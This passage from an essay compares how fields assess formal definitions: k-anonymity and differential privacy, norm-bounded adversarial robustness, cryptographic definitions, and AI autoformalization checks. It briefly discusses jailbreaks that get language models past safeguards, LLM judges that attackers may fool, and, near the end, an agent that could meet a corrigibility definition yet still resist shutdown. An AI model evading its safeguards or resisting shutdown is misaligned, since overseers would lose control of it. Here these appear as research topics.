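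Marklund and colleagues also admit that their gridworld can't show whether the definition matches what people mean by a catastrophe, since a person might not consider any path through a grid catastrophic. They therefore argue informally from an example in the computer game *Minecraft*, in which a player has spent a long time building a city. If a very short program arranged the blocks, the city would almost certainly be gone, which most players would call a catastrophe. A malicious agent could do worse, such as building a city of giant spiders for a player who is terrified of them. The argument is reasonable, but nobody can run it as a test. Krakovna and colleagues could run their tests in a gridworld because a broken vase is easy to recognize there, but a small grid contains nothing whose loss would be a catastrophe.

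## Do fields abandon weak definitions? Data privacy and adversarial examples

When general impact measures ran into trouble, most researchers on side effects turned to tests for particular kinds of damage. Other fields keep a definition for much longer. Lock-in occurs when a field keeps working on a definition after people know that it doesn't match the informal problem. Researchers in data privacy and adversarial examples both began with a definition that was convenient to work with. Privacy researchers replaced theirs within about a decade, but researchers on adversarial examples were still competing on theirs years after one of the people who introduced it had called it a toy problem.

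### Hiding in a group

A Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers the medical records of about 135,000 employees and their families. It had removed the names but left in each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes how she bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and looked up the governor, William Weld. Six voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. She had also estimated that ZIP code, birth date and sex could single out 87% of Americans.

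Sweeney's remedy starts with the quasi-identifier, the set of attributes that outsiders could look up elsewhere. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. Data holders can achieve this by making values vaguer, for example replacing an age of 29 with "20s". Someone who knows only a person's quasi-identifier then can't narrow the search to fewer than k rows. The definition is convenient because a program can check a table by counting rows.

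Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, show how it fails. These are three of the nine rows in their 3-anonymous table:

| Real ZIP code and age | Published ZIP code and age | Disease |
|---|---|---|
| 47677, 29 | 476xx, 20s | heart disease |
| 47602, 22 | 476xx, 20s | heart disease |
| 47678, 27 | 476xx, 20s | heart disease |

Suppose Alice knows that her neighbor Bob is 27, lives in ZIP code 47678 and is in the table. She can't tell which of the three rows is his, but all three patients have heart disease, so she knows Bob has it too. The definition hides which row is Bob's but not his diagnosis, which is what he wanted to protect.

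The table Sweeney used to illustrate 2-anonymity has the same flaw. Its two Black women born in 1965 both have hypertension, and its two white men born in 1967 both have chest pain.

### Two patches

In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues estimated how often everyone in a group would share a diagnosis, which would reveal it. If 60,000 patients are in groups of five, and three equally common diagnoses are unrelated to age or address, the chance that all five people in a group share a diagnosis is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1/81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would therefore reveal their members' diagnosis, exposing about 740 people. The researchers proposed ℓ-diversity, which requires at least ℓ "well-represented" diagnoses in each group.

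Li and his colleagues then found groups that were diverse but still revealing. In their example, 1% of 10,000 people have tested positive for a virus. A group with 49 positive results and one negative contains both possible values, and the entropy version of the definition rates it as more diverse than the whole table. Yet anyone who finds a neighbor in that group can be 98% sure that the neighbor is infected. Another group might contain three different stomach diseases, which would still reveal that everyone in it has a stomach disease.

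Li and colleagues' own definition, t-closeness, requires the distribution of diagnoses in each group to be within a distance t of the distribution in the whole table. If t is 0.1 in the virus example, no group can be more than 11% positive. This rules out the bad group, but it also limits what anyone can learn about how disease varies with age or place, which may be why a researcher wanted the data. They accept this limit because an observer who sees that relationship too clearly can use it to infer individual diagnoses.

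### The Netflix ratings

Both patches kept Sweeney's assumption that a data holder can tell which attributes outsiders might know. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million movie ratings by 480,000 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) measured how much an outsider would need to know to find a particular subscriber. Eight ratings with dates singled out 99% of records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. By comparing the data with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, Narayanan and Shmatikov identified the records of some known users and found apparent evidence of their political views.

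Any of these ratings could help identify a subscriber, and any could be sensitive, so the quasi-identifier can't be separated from the rest of the record. Most subscribers also had no close match in the data, so putting them into groups of identical records would have meant blurring the ratings until they were useless for recommendations.

The attack showed that the assumption behind k-anonymity and both patches was false for data like Netflix's. It did not break a k-anonymous table, because Netflix had not made its data k-anonymous.

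### Differential privacy

A different kind of definition, differential privacy, already existed by then. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced it in 2006 and gave an updated account in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017).

A strong definition of privacy would promise that nobody can learn anything about you from a database that they couldn't have learned without it. Ligett (2016), in *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*, asks whether this is desirable. Suppose everyone knows that Alice smokes, and a medical study finds that smoking is linked to lung disease. Her acquaintances now know that she is at high risk, but they would have learned this even if she had stayed out of the study. Differential privacy therefore promises only that including her record makes little difference to the results.

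Let M be a randomized method for answering questions about a dataset. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing your record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. If the study has a 10% chance of leading your insurer to charge you more when you don't take part, taking part can raise that chance to at most about 11%. This holds whatever the insurer knows or finds out later, so nobody has to guess which attributes are quasi-identifiers. Like the definition of a pseudorandom generator, this definition applies to a method, whereas Sweeney's applies to a finished table.

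A survey technique from 1965, randomized response, shows how the formula works. Researchers want to know how many people have done something embarrassing in the past week. Each person flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again, and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. Changing one person's true answer therefore changes the probability of what they say by a factor of at most

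(3/4) / (1/4) = 3 = e^(ln 3),

so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

The researchers can still estimate the total. If a share p of people have done it, about 1/4 + p/2 will say "yes", so 35% saying "yes" suggests that p is 20%. But an individual "yes" proves little. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that you had done it should raise that to 43% on hearing you say "yes".

Asking again with fresh coins would reveal more, and two answers of "yes" would raise the figure to 69%. Under the composition theorem, the values of ε add up across several results released about the same data. Data holders can therefore set a total budget and stop answering when they have used it up. By another theorem, further processing of a result cannot weaken the guarantee.

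Sweeney's definition and its patches have no such theorem. Suppose two hospitals publish 3-anonymous tables and Bob has been a patient at both. His group in one table lists flu, asthma and cancer, and his group in the other lists cancer, diabetes and a broken leg. Each table is 3-diverse, but if Bob went to both hospitals for the same illness, the two tables together reveal that he has cancer.

Dwork and her colleagues also proved their definition equivalent to ones modeled on semantic security. But ε has to be larger than the negligible values used in encryption. You can turn any dataset of 1,000 people into any other by removing and adding records one at a time, in at most 2,000 steps. If ε were one in a million, the probability of any result would differ by at most about 0.2% between the two datasets. The results would be almost the same whoever was in the data, so nobody could learn anything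 useful from them.

### What differential privacy leaves open

The definition of differential privacy doesn't determine how large ε should be, and Dwork and colleagues leave that choice to policy. According to the University of Washington's *Lecture 26*, practitioners tend to favor accuracy over privacy.

People also have to decide what counts as one record. Suppose a movie service protects each rating with ε = 0.1. For a subscriber with 200 ratings, the guarantee for the whole viewing history has an ε of 200 × 0.1 = 20, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of almost 500 million. Both guarantees are correct, but the subscriber probably cares about the one for the whole history.

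Small groups are another difficulty. To publish a count with ε = 0.1, a data holder can add random noise that is typically around 10. This hardly matters for a city with 50,000 children, but it can make the count for a street with eight children useless.

These questions led to a public dispute over the 2020 US Census. Census Bureau staff had reconstructed individual records from the published tables of the 2010 census. By matching these records with commercial data, they correctly identified about 52 million people. The Bureau therefore used differential privacy for 2020. Some demographers replied that many of the matches could be due to chance, and that the noise added for differential privacy would damage statistics on small places. Alabama sued in 2021, arguing that it would get inaccurate data for drawing voting districts, but a court refused to block the plan.

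While critics were pressing for accuracy, the Bureau raised its total ε for the redistricting data from an early trial value of 4.5 to 19.61. Taken alone, an ε of 19.61 allows one person's data to change the probability of a published result by a factor of more than 300 million. The Bureau spread the total over many statistics, so the protection for any one of them was stronger than this suggests, but it is still hard to say what the total guarantees a particular resident. The two sides disagreed about how serious the risk was and how much accuracy to give up to reduce it, so neither needed to dispute the theorems.

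### Small changes to pixels

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to an image, which people couldn't see, could make an accurate neural network misclassify it. Researchers call an input that someone has designed to cause such a mistake an adversarial example. To study the problem, they mostly used a narrower definition based on the size of the change. A classifier f is robust on an image x with correct label y if

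f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, often as the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8, which researchers write as r = 8/255. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly after the worst change within the limit.

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced this measure in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and they hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. A change this small shouldn't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so the correct label stays the same and nobody has to check the new image. Programs can also search for changes that cause errors.

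Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found essentially the same rules in well over fifty papers on defenses, many of which cited security as their motivation. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need to make an unnoticeable change, but found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, because their viewers won't mind. Spammers can write whatever they like, so they don't start from a random email and alter it slightly.

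The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel barely affects how it looks, but is usually a large change under the norm.

Many defenses improved robust accuracy but made more mistakes on ordinary images, which can help an attacker who isn't bound by the rules. If a defense lowers ordinary accuracy from 95% to 87%, an attacker who submits unaltered photos until one fools the system will need about 8 attempts on average instead of 20. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues about part of this and thought designers should weigh both kinds of error by how often they expect attackers. In one comparison of models, a defended classifier was worth using only if attackers of the specified kind would be present at least 7.1% of the time.

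Gilmer's team also tested the best available defense for images of handwritten digits, which other researchers had failed to break within the usual limit. When the team allowed any change to the background that left the digit readable, the defense's accuracy fell to zero. The team concluded that the best solutions to the toy problem mostly optimize the measure directly and, contrary to hopes in 2014, don't seem to generalize.

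Researchers kept working on the measure. *Initial Query* lists a 2019 method with 59.5% robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten categories. The best of three results in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* is 71.1%, from a 2023 method. Even that classifier fails on almost three in ten images under changes that most people would ignore.

### The toy problem's defenders

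Researchers also have reasons unrelated to attackers for studying small changes to images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that programs that beat people on ordinary images can do no better than random guessing on slightly altered ones. This suggests that the programs make decisions very differently from people, and robust accuracy measures progress in closing that gap.

A second argument for the norm-bounded definition is that robustness to small changes is necessary for security, though not sufficient. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Position*, and some of them had spent years breaking other people's defenses. They describe the norm-bounded problem as still largely unsolved, and argue that researchers who can't solve a small, exact problem have little hope of solving a larger, vaguer one.

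Their main concern is that work on language models has made things worse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. To tell whether one has worked, researchers must decide whether the output is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. They often use another language model as the judge. Some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, and attackers may be able to fool the judge too.

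There is also no obvious limit to place on someone attacking a language model. With images, the attacker could make only small changes, which ensured that the correct label stayed the same. But there are some answers a language model should never give, whatever the input, so there is no reason to consider only small changes to the input.

Rando and colleagues describe a similar shift in machine unlearning. Researchers first defined unlearning as removing one data point's influence, so that the model would be indistinguishable from one never trained on that point. That problem has exact solutions. Now people want to remove dangerous knowledge about biological weapons while keeping the rest of biology, and nobody has defined the boundary between them.

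The argument from necessity is a good reason to keep the toy problem as a test of understanding, but it doesn't show that a higher score makes a deployed system safer. A method that gains robust accuracy by making more ordinary mistakes may better meet one necessary condition and still leave the system easier to attack overall. Researchers who study how networks perceive images therefore have good reason to keep using the measure, while those who promise security need to show that it matches a real attack. Rando and his colleagues likewise want authors to state which purpose they have.

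### Why only one field switched

Privacy researchers could point to a governor's medical records and real people's viewing habits, examples that anyone could understand. Most of the striking demonstrations in research on adversarial examples showed that a defense had failed to meet the definition. Gilmer's group counted 18 defenses that later attacks had shown to be weaker than reported, and the natural response was to build another defense that did meet the definition. Bob's table had met the privacy definition and still revealed his illness. The test on handwritten digits also showed that meeting the definition wasn't enough, but it didn't hurt anybody.

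The dates limit how much this can explain. Differential privacy appeared two years before the Netflix paper, so the attack in that paper can't have prompted it, though it may have helped persuade people to adopt it. Li and his colleagues were still trying to fix k-anonymity in 2007, a year after differential privacy appeared.

One possible explanation for the difference between the two fields is who was harmed when a definition failed. Subscribers sued Netflix, which canceled plans for a second contest in 2010. Few people had a similar reason to complain about norm-bounded robustness. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organizations had heard of adversarial examples, but found the threat futuristic and lacked tools to deal with it. Some machine learning research on spam, malware and network intrusion, which Gilmer and colleagues exempt from their criticism, supports this explanation.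 One group, for example, had noticed that spammers were misspelling telltale words, and designed a filter to cope with it. These researchers had real attackers to study and customers who noticed when a filter failed.

Differential privacy was a replacement that people could use, because it came with simple methods for meeting it and a composition theorem that let them combine those methods into larger systems. By 2016 Google and Apple were both using versions of it to collect data from users. Research on adversarial examples has no comparable replacement. Gilmer and his colleagues suggested allowing any change that preserves an image's content, but only a person can judge whether the content is the same, so a program can't search through all such changes or prove that none of them fools the model.

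This is probably the most important difference, because researchers need an alternative definition before they can switch. But useful theorems are better at explaining why people adopt a definition than at showing that it is right. Norm-bounded robustness was also productive, supporting hundreds of papers.

A single number lets researchers rank their methods, and a paper that reports a different one is harder to compare with earlier work. This must have helped keep the pixel measure in use after 2018. Many researchers still moved to language models, which had no agreed measure, because they were a more important kind of system. The testing researchers of the 1970s had similarly dropped their fairness criteria without finding better ones. Rando and his colleagues want some of those who moved to return to small problems with exact definitions, and suggest jailbreaks of a fixed length as a possible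 start.

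## Which early signs separate useful definitions from premature ones

Researchers who worked on k-anonymity or on small changes to pixels spent years on a definition before it became clear that meeting it didn't solve the problem. Rogaway describes two ways to judge a definition. You can argue from immediately visible properties, such as elegance or a strong intuition, or you can wait and see what people do with it. He prefers to wait, and mainly measures a definition's worth by how many people and papers use it and how far they say interesting things with it.

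His best example is NP-completeness, which comes from outside cryptography. Roughly, a problem is NP-complete if it is among the hardest of the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In 1995 Christos Papadimitriou found that the term appeared in more than 6,000 papers a year, more than "compiler", "database" or "operating system" did.

A definition's early popularity can mislead in both directions. The 1993 definitions of entity authentication and key exchange took years to catch on. Rogaway recalls that theorists found the problem alien and uninteresting, and that practitioners felt the same about definitions and proofs. Researchers later used the framework to analyze Kerberos, SSH and TLS. OAE1, a faulty definition of encryption for long streams of data, was popular almost immediately, so comparing the two by popularity after two years would have favored the faulty one.

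Whether a definition seems useful also depends on when you judge it. In 2012 Rogaway counted more than 17,000 scholarly articles on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. He thought the proofs had barely affected practice. Cryptocurrency developers have since built them into working systems.

Rogaway judges a definition by how well it serves some community, but in safety work the researchers who write papers about a definition may not be the people who suffer if it is wrong. Hundreds of papers used the limit on pixel changes, but their number didn't show whether a self-driving car would stop at a damaged sign.

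However, Rogaway thinks early judgment can work. He warns that definitional choices that don't capture a strong intuition are usually wrong, and a researcher can notice on the first day that a choice doesn't capture one.

### Seven checks for the first months

The cases suggest seven checks that a small team could finish within a few months of writing a definition:

- Ask people who have the problem whether they would want a system that met the definition and did nothing more.
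- Spend a week trying to invent a useless or dangerous system that meets the definition. Then look for a good system that fails it.
- Apply the definition to existing proposals, and see whether it turns up faults.
- Ask someone who hasn't seen the definition to define the same goal, then try to prove the two equivalent.
- Change the arbitrary details and see whether the central idea survives.
- Write down every bridging assumption, along with an observation that would refute it.
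- Name someone who would notice if a system met the definition and the problem remained.

Wentworth's uniqueness test and Turner's test of reading the concept back from the formula could be added to this list, but they check a formula against a concept, and several of the failures came from choosing the wrong concept.

### Would anyone want it?

Entity authentication is the clearest example. In *Entity Authentication and Key Distribution* (1993), Bellare and Rogaway called both "central problems in computing practice". Researchers had written hundreds of papers on them, and an alarming share of the proposed protocols had turned out to be flawed.

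In Bellare and Rogaway's model, the adversary carries every message between Alice and Bob, so it is hard to say what it means for Alice to be talking to Bob. But an adversary who passes each message along faithfully does no more harm than a wire. Bellare and Rogaway therefore call a protocol secure if faithful delivery is essentially the only way to make either of them accept. They proved that some simple, efficient protocols meet this definition.

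None of this explains what Alice gains by learning that Bob was there a moment ago. Rogaway writes that the goal's apparent pointlessness already disturbed him while he was working on it. Another early sign is in the 1993 paper itself, which notes that authentication usually comes with a session key that the partners then use to protect their messages. If a researcher had described to a network engineer a protocol that provided authentication but no key, the engineer would probably have asked for the key.

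Whether a definition is useful depends on who has the problem. A lock that reads a smartcard may need only assurance that the card is genuine, because it opens at once and exchanges nothing further with the card. Checking a definition's usefulness is therefore more useful if the researcher first writes down who has the problem and what they will do next.

The same check would have found several faults in OAE1 without any cryptanalysis. People wanted encryption that could work on a long message piece by piece, because a device might have little memory or a viewer might not want to wait for a whole film. Rogaway points out that OAE1 in effect made the receiver hold the entire message before releasing any of it. Someone who works in video streaming could have quickly raised this objection. OAE1 also set the size of the pieces to the cipher's block size, often 128 bits, which has nothing to do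 with how much memory a device has. And it covered only messages whose length was an exact multiple of that size.

### Bad systems that pass and good systems that fail

A definition can go wrong by admitting bad systems, such as the program that always returns an empty list or the table that reveals Bob's heart disease. It can also go wrong by excluding every good system.

Rogaway gives the example of a hash function with 160-bit outputs. There are more 161-bit strings than possible outputs, so some pairs of strings must share an output. Engineers want these collisions to be hard to find. A natural definition requires that no efficient algorithm output a collision. But for any such hash function, there is a short program that prints a collision already written into it. That program exists even if nobody knows which collision to write, so every hash function fails the definition.

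Theorists usually avoid this by defining a whole family of hash functions, from which the user picks one at random. Real hash functions such as SHA-1 don't come in families, so the definition no longer describes what engineers use. In 2006 Rogaway proposed changing the theorems instead, so that a proof gives an explicit method for turning any attack on a protocol into a collision. Then nobody can carry out the attack unless they can also find a collision.

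A definition that fails this check may need only a repair. Rogaway expects the first version of any complex definition to contain poor choices or outright errors. Rackoff's counterexample to the definition of session keys led to a small change in the rules that left the central idea alone. But each repair to k-anonymity kept the groups of similar rows and soon had a counterexample of its own. OAE1 also needed a deeper change. Rogaway and his colleagues had to redefine what kind of object an encryption scheme was, so that users could cut messages into pieces of any length. A team that has to make a second or third repair should suspect the central idea.

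### When definitions agree

Agreement between definitions is good evidence only if people reached them separately. The replacement for OAE1 does well by this standard, since two other groups had already published related definitions and Netflix had posted a protocol that did virtually the same thing. When Rogaway and his colleagues defined garbled circuits, they wrote two definitions. In the first, an adversary tries to tell two computations apart, and in the second, a simulator has to fake the output. The second definition implies the first, and the first implies the second with a modest extra condition. This suggests that the wording doesn't matter much, though the same team wrote both.

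Entity authentication shows why agreement on a definition is a limited sign that the definition is useful. Bellare and Rogaway trace their main idea, that the two partners' records of a conversation should match, to work by Ray Bird and colleagues at IBM and then by Diffie, van Oorschot and Wiener. The three groups had much the same notion, but they didn't reach it independently, because each later group built on the one before. Agreement on how to define a goal also wouldn't show that the goal was worth having.

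### Scoring the signs

The table applies five of the checks to eight definitions, using only what people knew, or could have worked out, when each definition appeared. "Yes" counts in the definition's favor. Bold marks an answer that later events contradicted, and a question mark means there is too little evidence to answer.

| Definition | People would want it | No bad system found | Reveals faults | Assumptions written down | Someone would notice errors | Later verdict |
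|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic security (1984) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | useful |
| Entity authentication (1993) | no | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | no | little use |
| Session keys (1995) | yes | **no** | ? | yes | yes | useful after repair |
| Authenticated encryption (2000) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | useful |
| k-anonymity (2002) | no | no | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | replaced |
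| Differential privacy (2006) | yes | yes | ? | yes | **no** | useful |
| OAE1 (2012) | no | no | ? | ? | **yes** | flawed |
| Small pixel changes (2014) | no | no | **yes** | **yes** | no | poor guide to security |

The table leaves out agreement and small changes, because few of these definitions had an independent rival at the time and few researchers reported which variants they had tried. It also leaves out fairness, power, impact and corrigibility, because people still disagree about whether those definitions are useful, or it is too early to tell.

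Revealing faults in existing systems was the least reliable sign of a useful definition, giving the right answer in only two of the five cases that have one. Rogaway says the first person to define a complicated goal can normally break all the existing protocols for it without much effort. That is a good reason to write definitions, but existing systems will fail almost any demanding requirement. The Massachusetts health records failed k-anonymity, and ordinary neural networks failed on slightly altered images. Those faults were real, but removing them left patients and drivers unprotected.

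Checking whether a definition's assumptions were written down gave the wrong answer in three of seven cases. The Netflix attack came six years after Sweeney published her assumption about what outsiders might know, and Gilmer's group tested the toy problem four years after Goodfellow and his colleagues proposed it. The useful part of this check is identifying an observation that would refute the assumption, but someone still has to make that observation.

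Knowing whether anyone would notice an error is more useful for predicting how long a bad definition will last than for judging whether a definition is bad. Patients and companies had reasons to care about k-anonymity and OAE1, and researchers replaced k-anonymity within about a decade and published OAE1's faults within three years. The pixel limit had no such critics among its users. Differential privacy, however, is useful even though a resident can't easily tell if the Census Bureau has set ε too high.

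The search for bad systems did not reveal the problem with entity authentication, because the protocols did what the definition required. It also wrongly ruled out the definition of session keys, which needed only a repair.

### Hindsight and missing failures

Asking whether people would want the system gave the right answer in all eight cases, which is suspicious because whoever fills in such a table already knows the outcomes in the last column. In 2002, many patients would probably have said yes if asked whether they wanted their record to be one of several that looked alike. A dozen teams of skilled designers evidently thought users wanted OAE1. The question works well only if the asker thinks of the neighbor who knows Bob's age, or the viewer waiting for a film, and these details are much easier to think of afterwards.

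The answers depend heavily on what the tester can imagine. Semantic security gets a "yes" in the column for bad systems if the tester thinks only of an eavesdropper, but a tester who had thought of sealed bids in 1984 would have written "no".

The sample is also small and badly skewed. Half of the rows rest largely on Rogaway's accounts of his own work. Definitions that nobody adopted are missing because they are rarely documented. For example, Rogaway mentions that a good cipher could be defined as one for which it is hard to recover the key, or to recover the plaintext, or to predict the ciphertext. He reports that none of these definitions gives designers a convenient component, but not who tried them or for how long. Without a record of such failures, nobody can say how often a definition passes every check and still fails.

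For now, a bad answer to the questions about demand and bad systems is a good reason to reconsider the definition. Good answers are much weaker evidence that it is useful, because they may only mean that nobody has thought of the right user or attack.

### What cheap proofs change

Rogaway's retrospective measure depended partly on proofs being hard to produce. When a theorem took months to prove, a paper that used a definition showed that a trained person had thought the definition worth months of work. AI systems have now made theorems much easier to prove.

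The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665, despite a new limit of five per author. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee justifies this and other new rules by explaining that AI tools let authors solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone would study it. The committee expects that many such authors couldn't name the natural next questions.

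The same document reports that submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, went from 12,000 for 2025 to 60,000 for 2027. A definition that appeared in a constant share of those submissions would appear in five times as many papers, even if nobody found it more useful. The count is now better evidence of how easily an AI system can prove things from a definition than of how useful the definition is. It is still worth asking whether people say interesting things with it, but answering that requires reading the papers.

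STOC now requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes with every submission. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear in person and explain why the problem matters, why the results are interesting, and how the proofs work. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This comes close to asking authors to defend their definitions aloud. It tests whether they can give reasons, but people could also have given fluent reasons for working on entity authentication in 1993.

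### Does the formal statement match?

Some researchers now check whether the theorems that AI systems prove are the ones people wanted. In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared formal statements with informal descriptions for 201 main results from 173 of OpenAI's mathematical projects. In one project, the manuscript claims that a certain kind of two-dimensional shape exists. The Lean theorem is weaker because it requires the shape to have the other properties but not to be two-dimensional.

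The gap was hard to see because the theorem's text is little more than a name. Its meaning is spread across other definitions, in code that contains 4,550 of them. Shen and colleagues wrote a tool that picks out the 24 that matter. OpenAI had acknowledged in its notes that the proof left out the dimension, but an AI reviewer with access to the whole project still reported that the formal statement matched the claim. The wider review is preliminary, and human experts haven't yet judged its results.

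Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, tried to detect such mismatches automatically. Their program derives other statements that should or shouldn't follow from the informal statement, then uses Lean to check whether they follow from the formal version. Suppose the informal claim is that every whole number has a prime above it, but the formal version is only that some whole number does. The first implies there is a prime above a million, while the second does not. On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of informal and formal statements, the program caught 89.6% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the good translations. An AI judge caught 63.3% of the mismatches, and checking that Lean accepted the statement as well formed caught 41.2%.

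A week's search for bad examples would have improved their definition of a good translation. It requires that the formal statement be provably equivalent, using Lean's library, to the versions competent mathematicians would accept. But any two theorems are provably equivalent, because each can be proved without the other. By this definition, 1 + 1 = 2 is a good translation of the claim that there are infinitely many primes. The program avoids the worst of these errors because it gives Lean at most 30 seconds per question, so it tests only what Lean can prove quickly. That may be a decent proxy for whether two statements mean the same thing, but it can still give the wrong answer. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) avoids the problem by having reviewers compare the objects, assumptions and relationships in the two statements, regardless of whether the statements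 are true or anyone can prove them.

All three projects start from informal mathematics, which is already fairly precise. Everyone agrees on what "two-dimensional" means, so once a reviewer finds the gap, nobody disputes it. Comparing a formal definition of harm with what people mean by harm is much harder, and none of these tools does it.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry that AI-written safety documents can look coherent even when no human understands the argument. They want whoever decides to deploy a system to list its simplifying assumptions and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. The decision maker must also show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument. When Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company, looking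 for doubtful assumptions led them to change the system's design as well as the document. They haven't yet tested whether their questions can distinguish decision makers who understand the argument from those who don't.

An AI system that can prove theorems from a definition can also look for bad systems that meet it, and can try many variants in the time a person would need for one. Teams now have less excuse for publishing a definition without running such a search.

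### A test that looks forward

Researchers could test the early signs by recording predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. They would choose a few conferences and collect every new safety definition published there in a year, including the dull ones, so that failures stay in the sample. Several reviewers would run the seven checks on each definition and record the probability that it succeeds within five years. "Success" needs a fixed meaning that doesn't depend on the number of papers. For instance, a definition could count as successful if people outside the group that proposed it have used it to make a decision about a real system, and nobody has shown that a system can meet it and leave the original problem unsolved.

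The usual way to score such forecasts is to take the difference between the probability and the result, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and square it. Lower scores are better. Suppose 20 of 100 definitions succeed. A forecaster who ignores the checks and always says 20% has an average score of

0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16.

Suppose the checks pick out 20 of 100 definitions as promising, and 12 of those succeed, compared with 8 of the other 80. A forecaster who gives the first group a 60% chance and the second 10% gets a Brier score of 0.12. Giving every definition a 20% chance would score 0.16. If reviewers who used the checks couldn't score lower than that, the signs wouldn't help predict success, however well they seem to fit the history of cryptography. Scoring each check separately would also show whether asking about demand still helps when the reviewer doesn't know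 whether the definition succeeded.

Good candidates for early review include Marklund and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe, published in November 2026, and Thornley's Neutrality, which has so far been tested only on small models. For Neutrality, reviewers could write down today whether they expect an operator to want a neutral agent despite the work it gives up, and who would notice if an agent met the definition but still resisted shutdown.

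Running the checks could change the result, because authors who hear about a fault will try to repair it. The organizers could send the reviews to a randomly chosen half of the authors and seal the rest. The sealed half would show whether the signs predict anything, and comparing the two halves would show whether early criticism improves definitions. Sealing a review would be wrong if someone was about to rely on the definition in a deployed system, so the organizers would have to release those reviews and exclude the definitions from the comparison.
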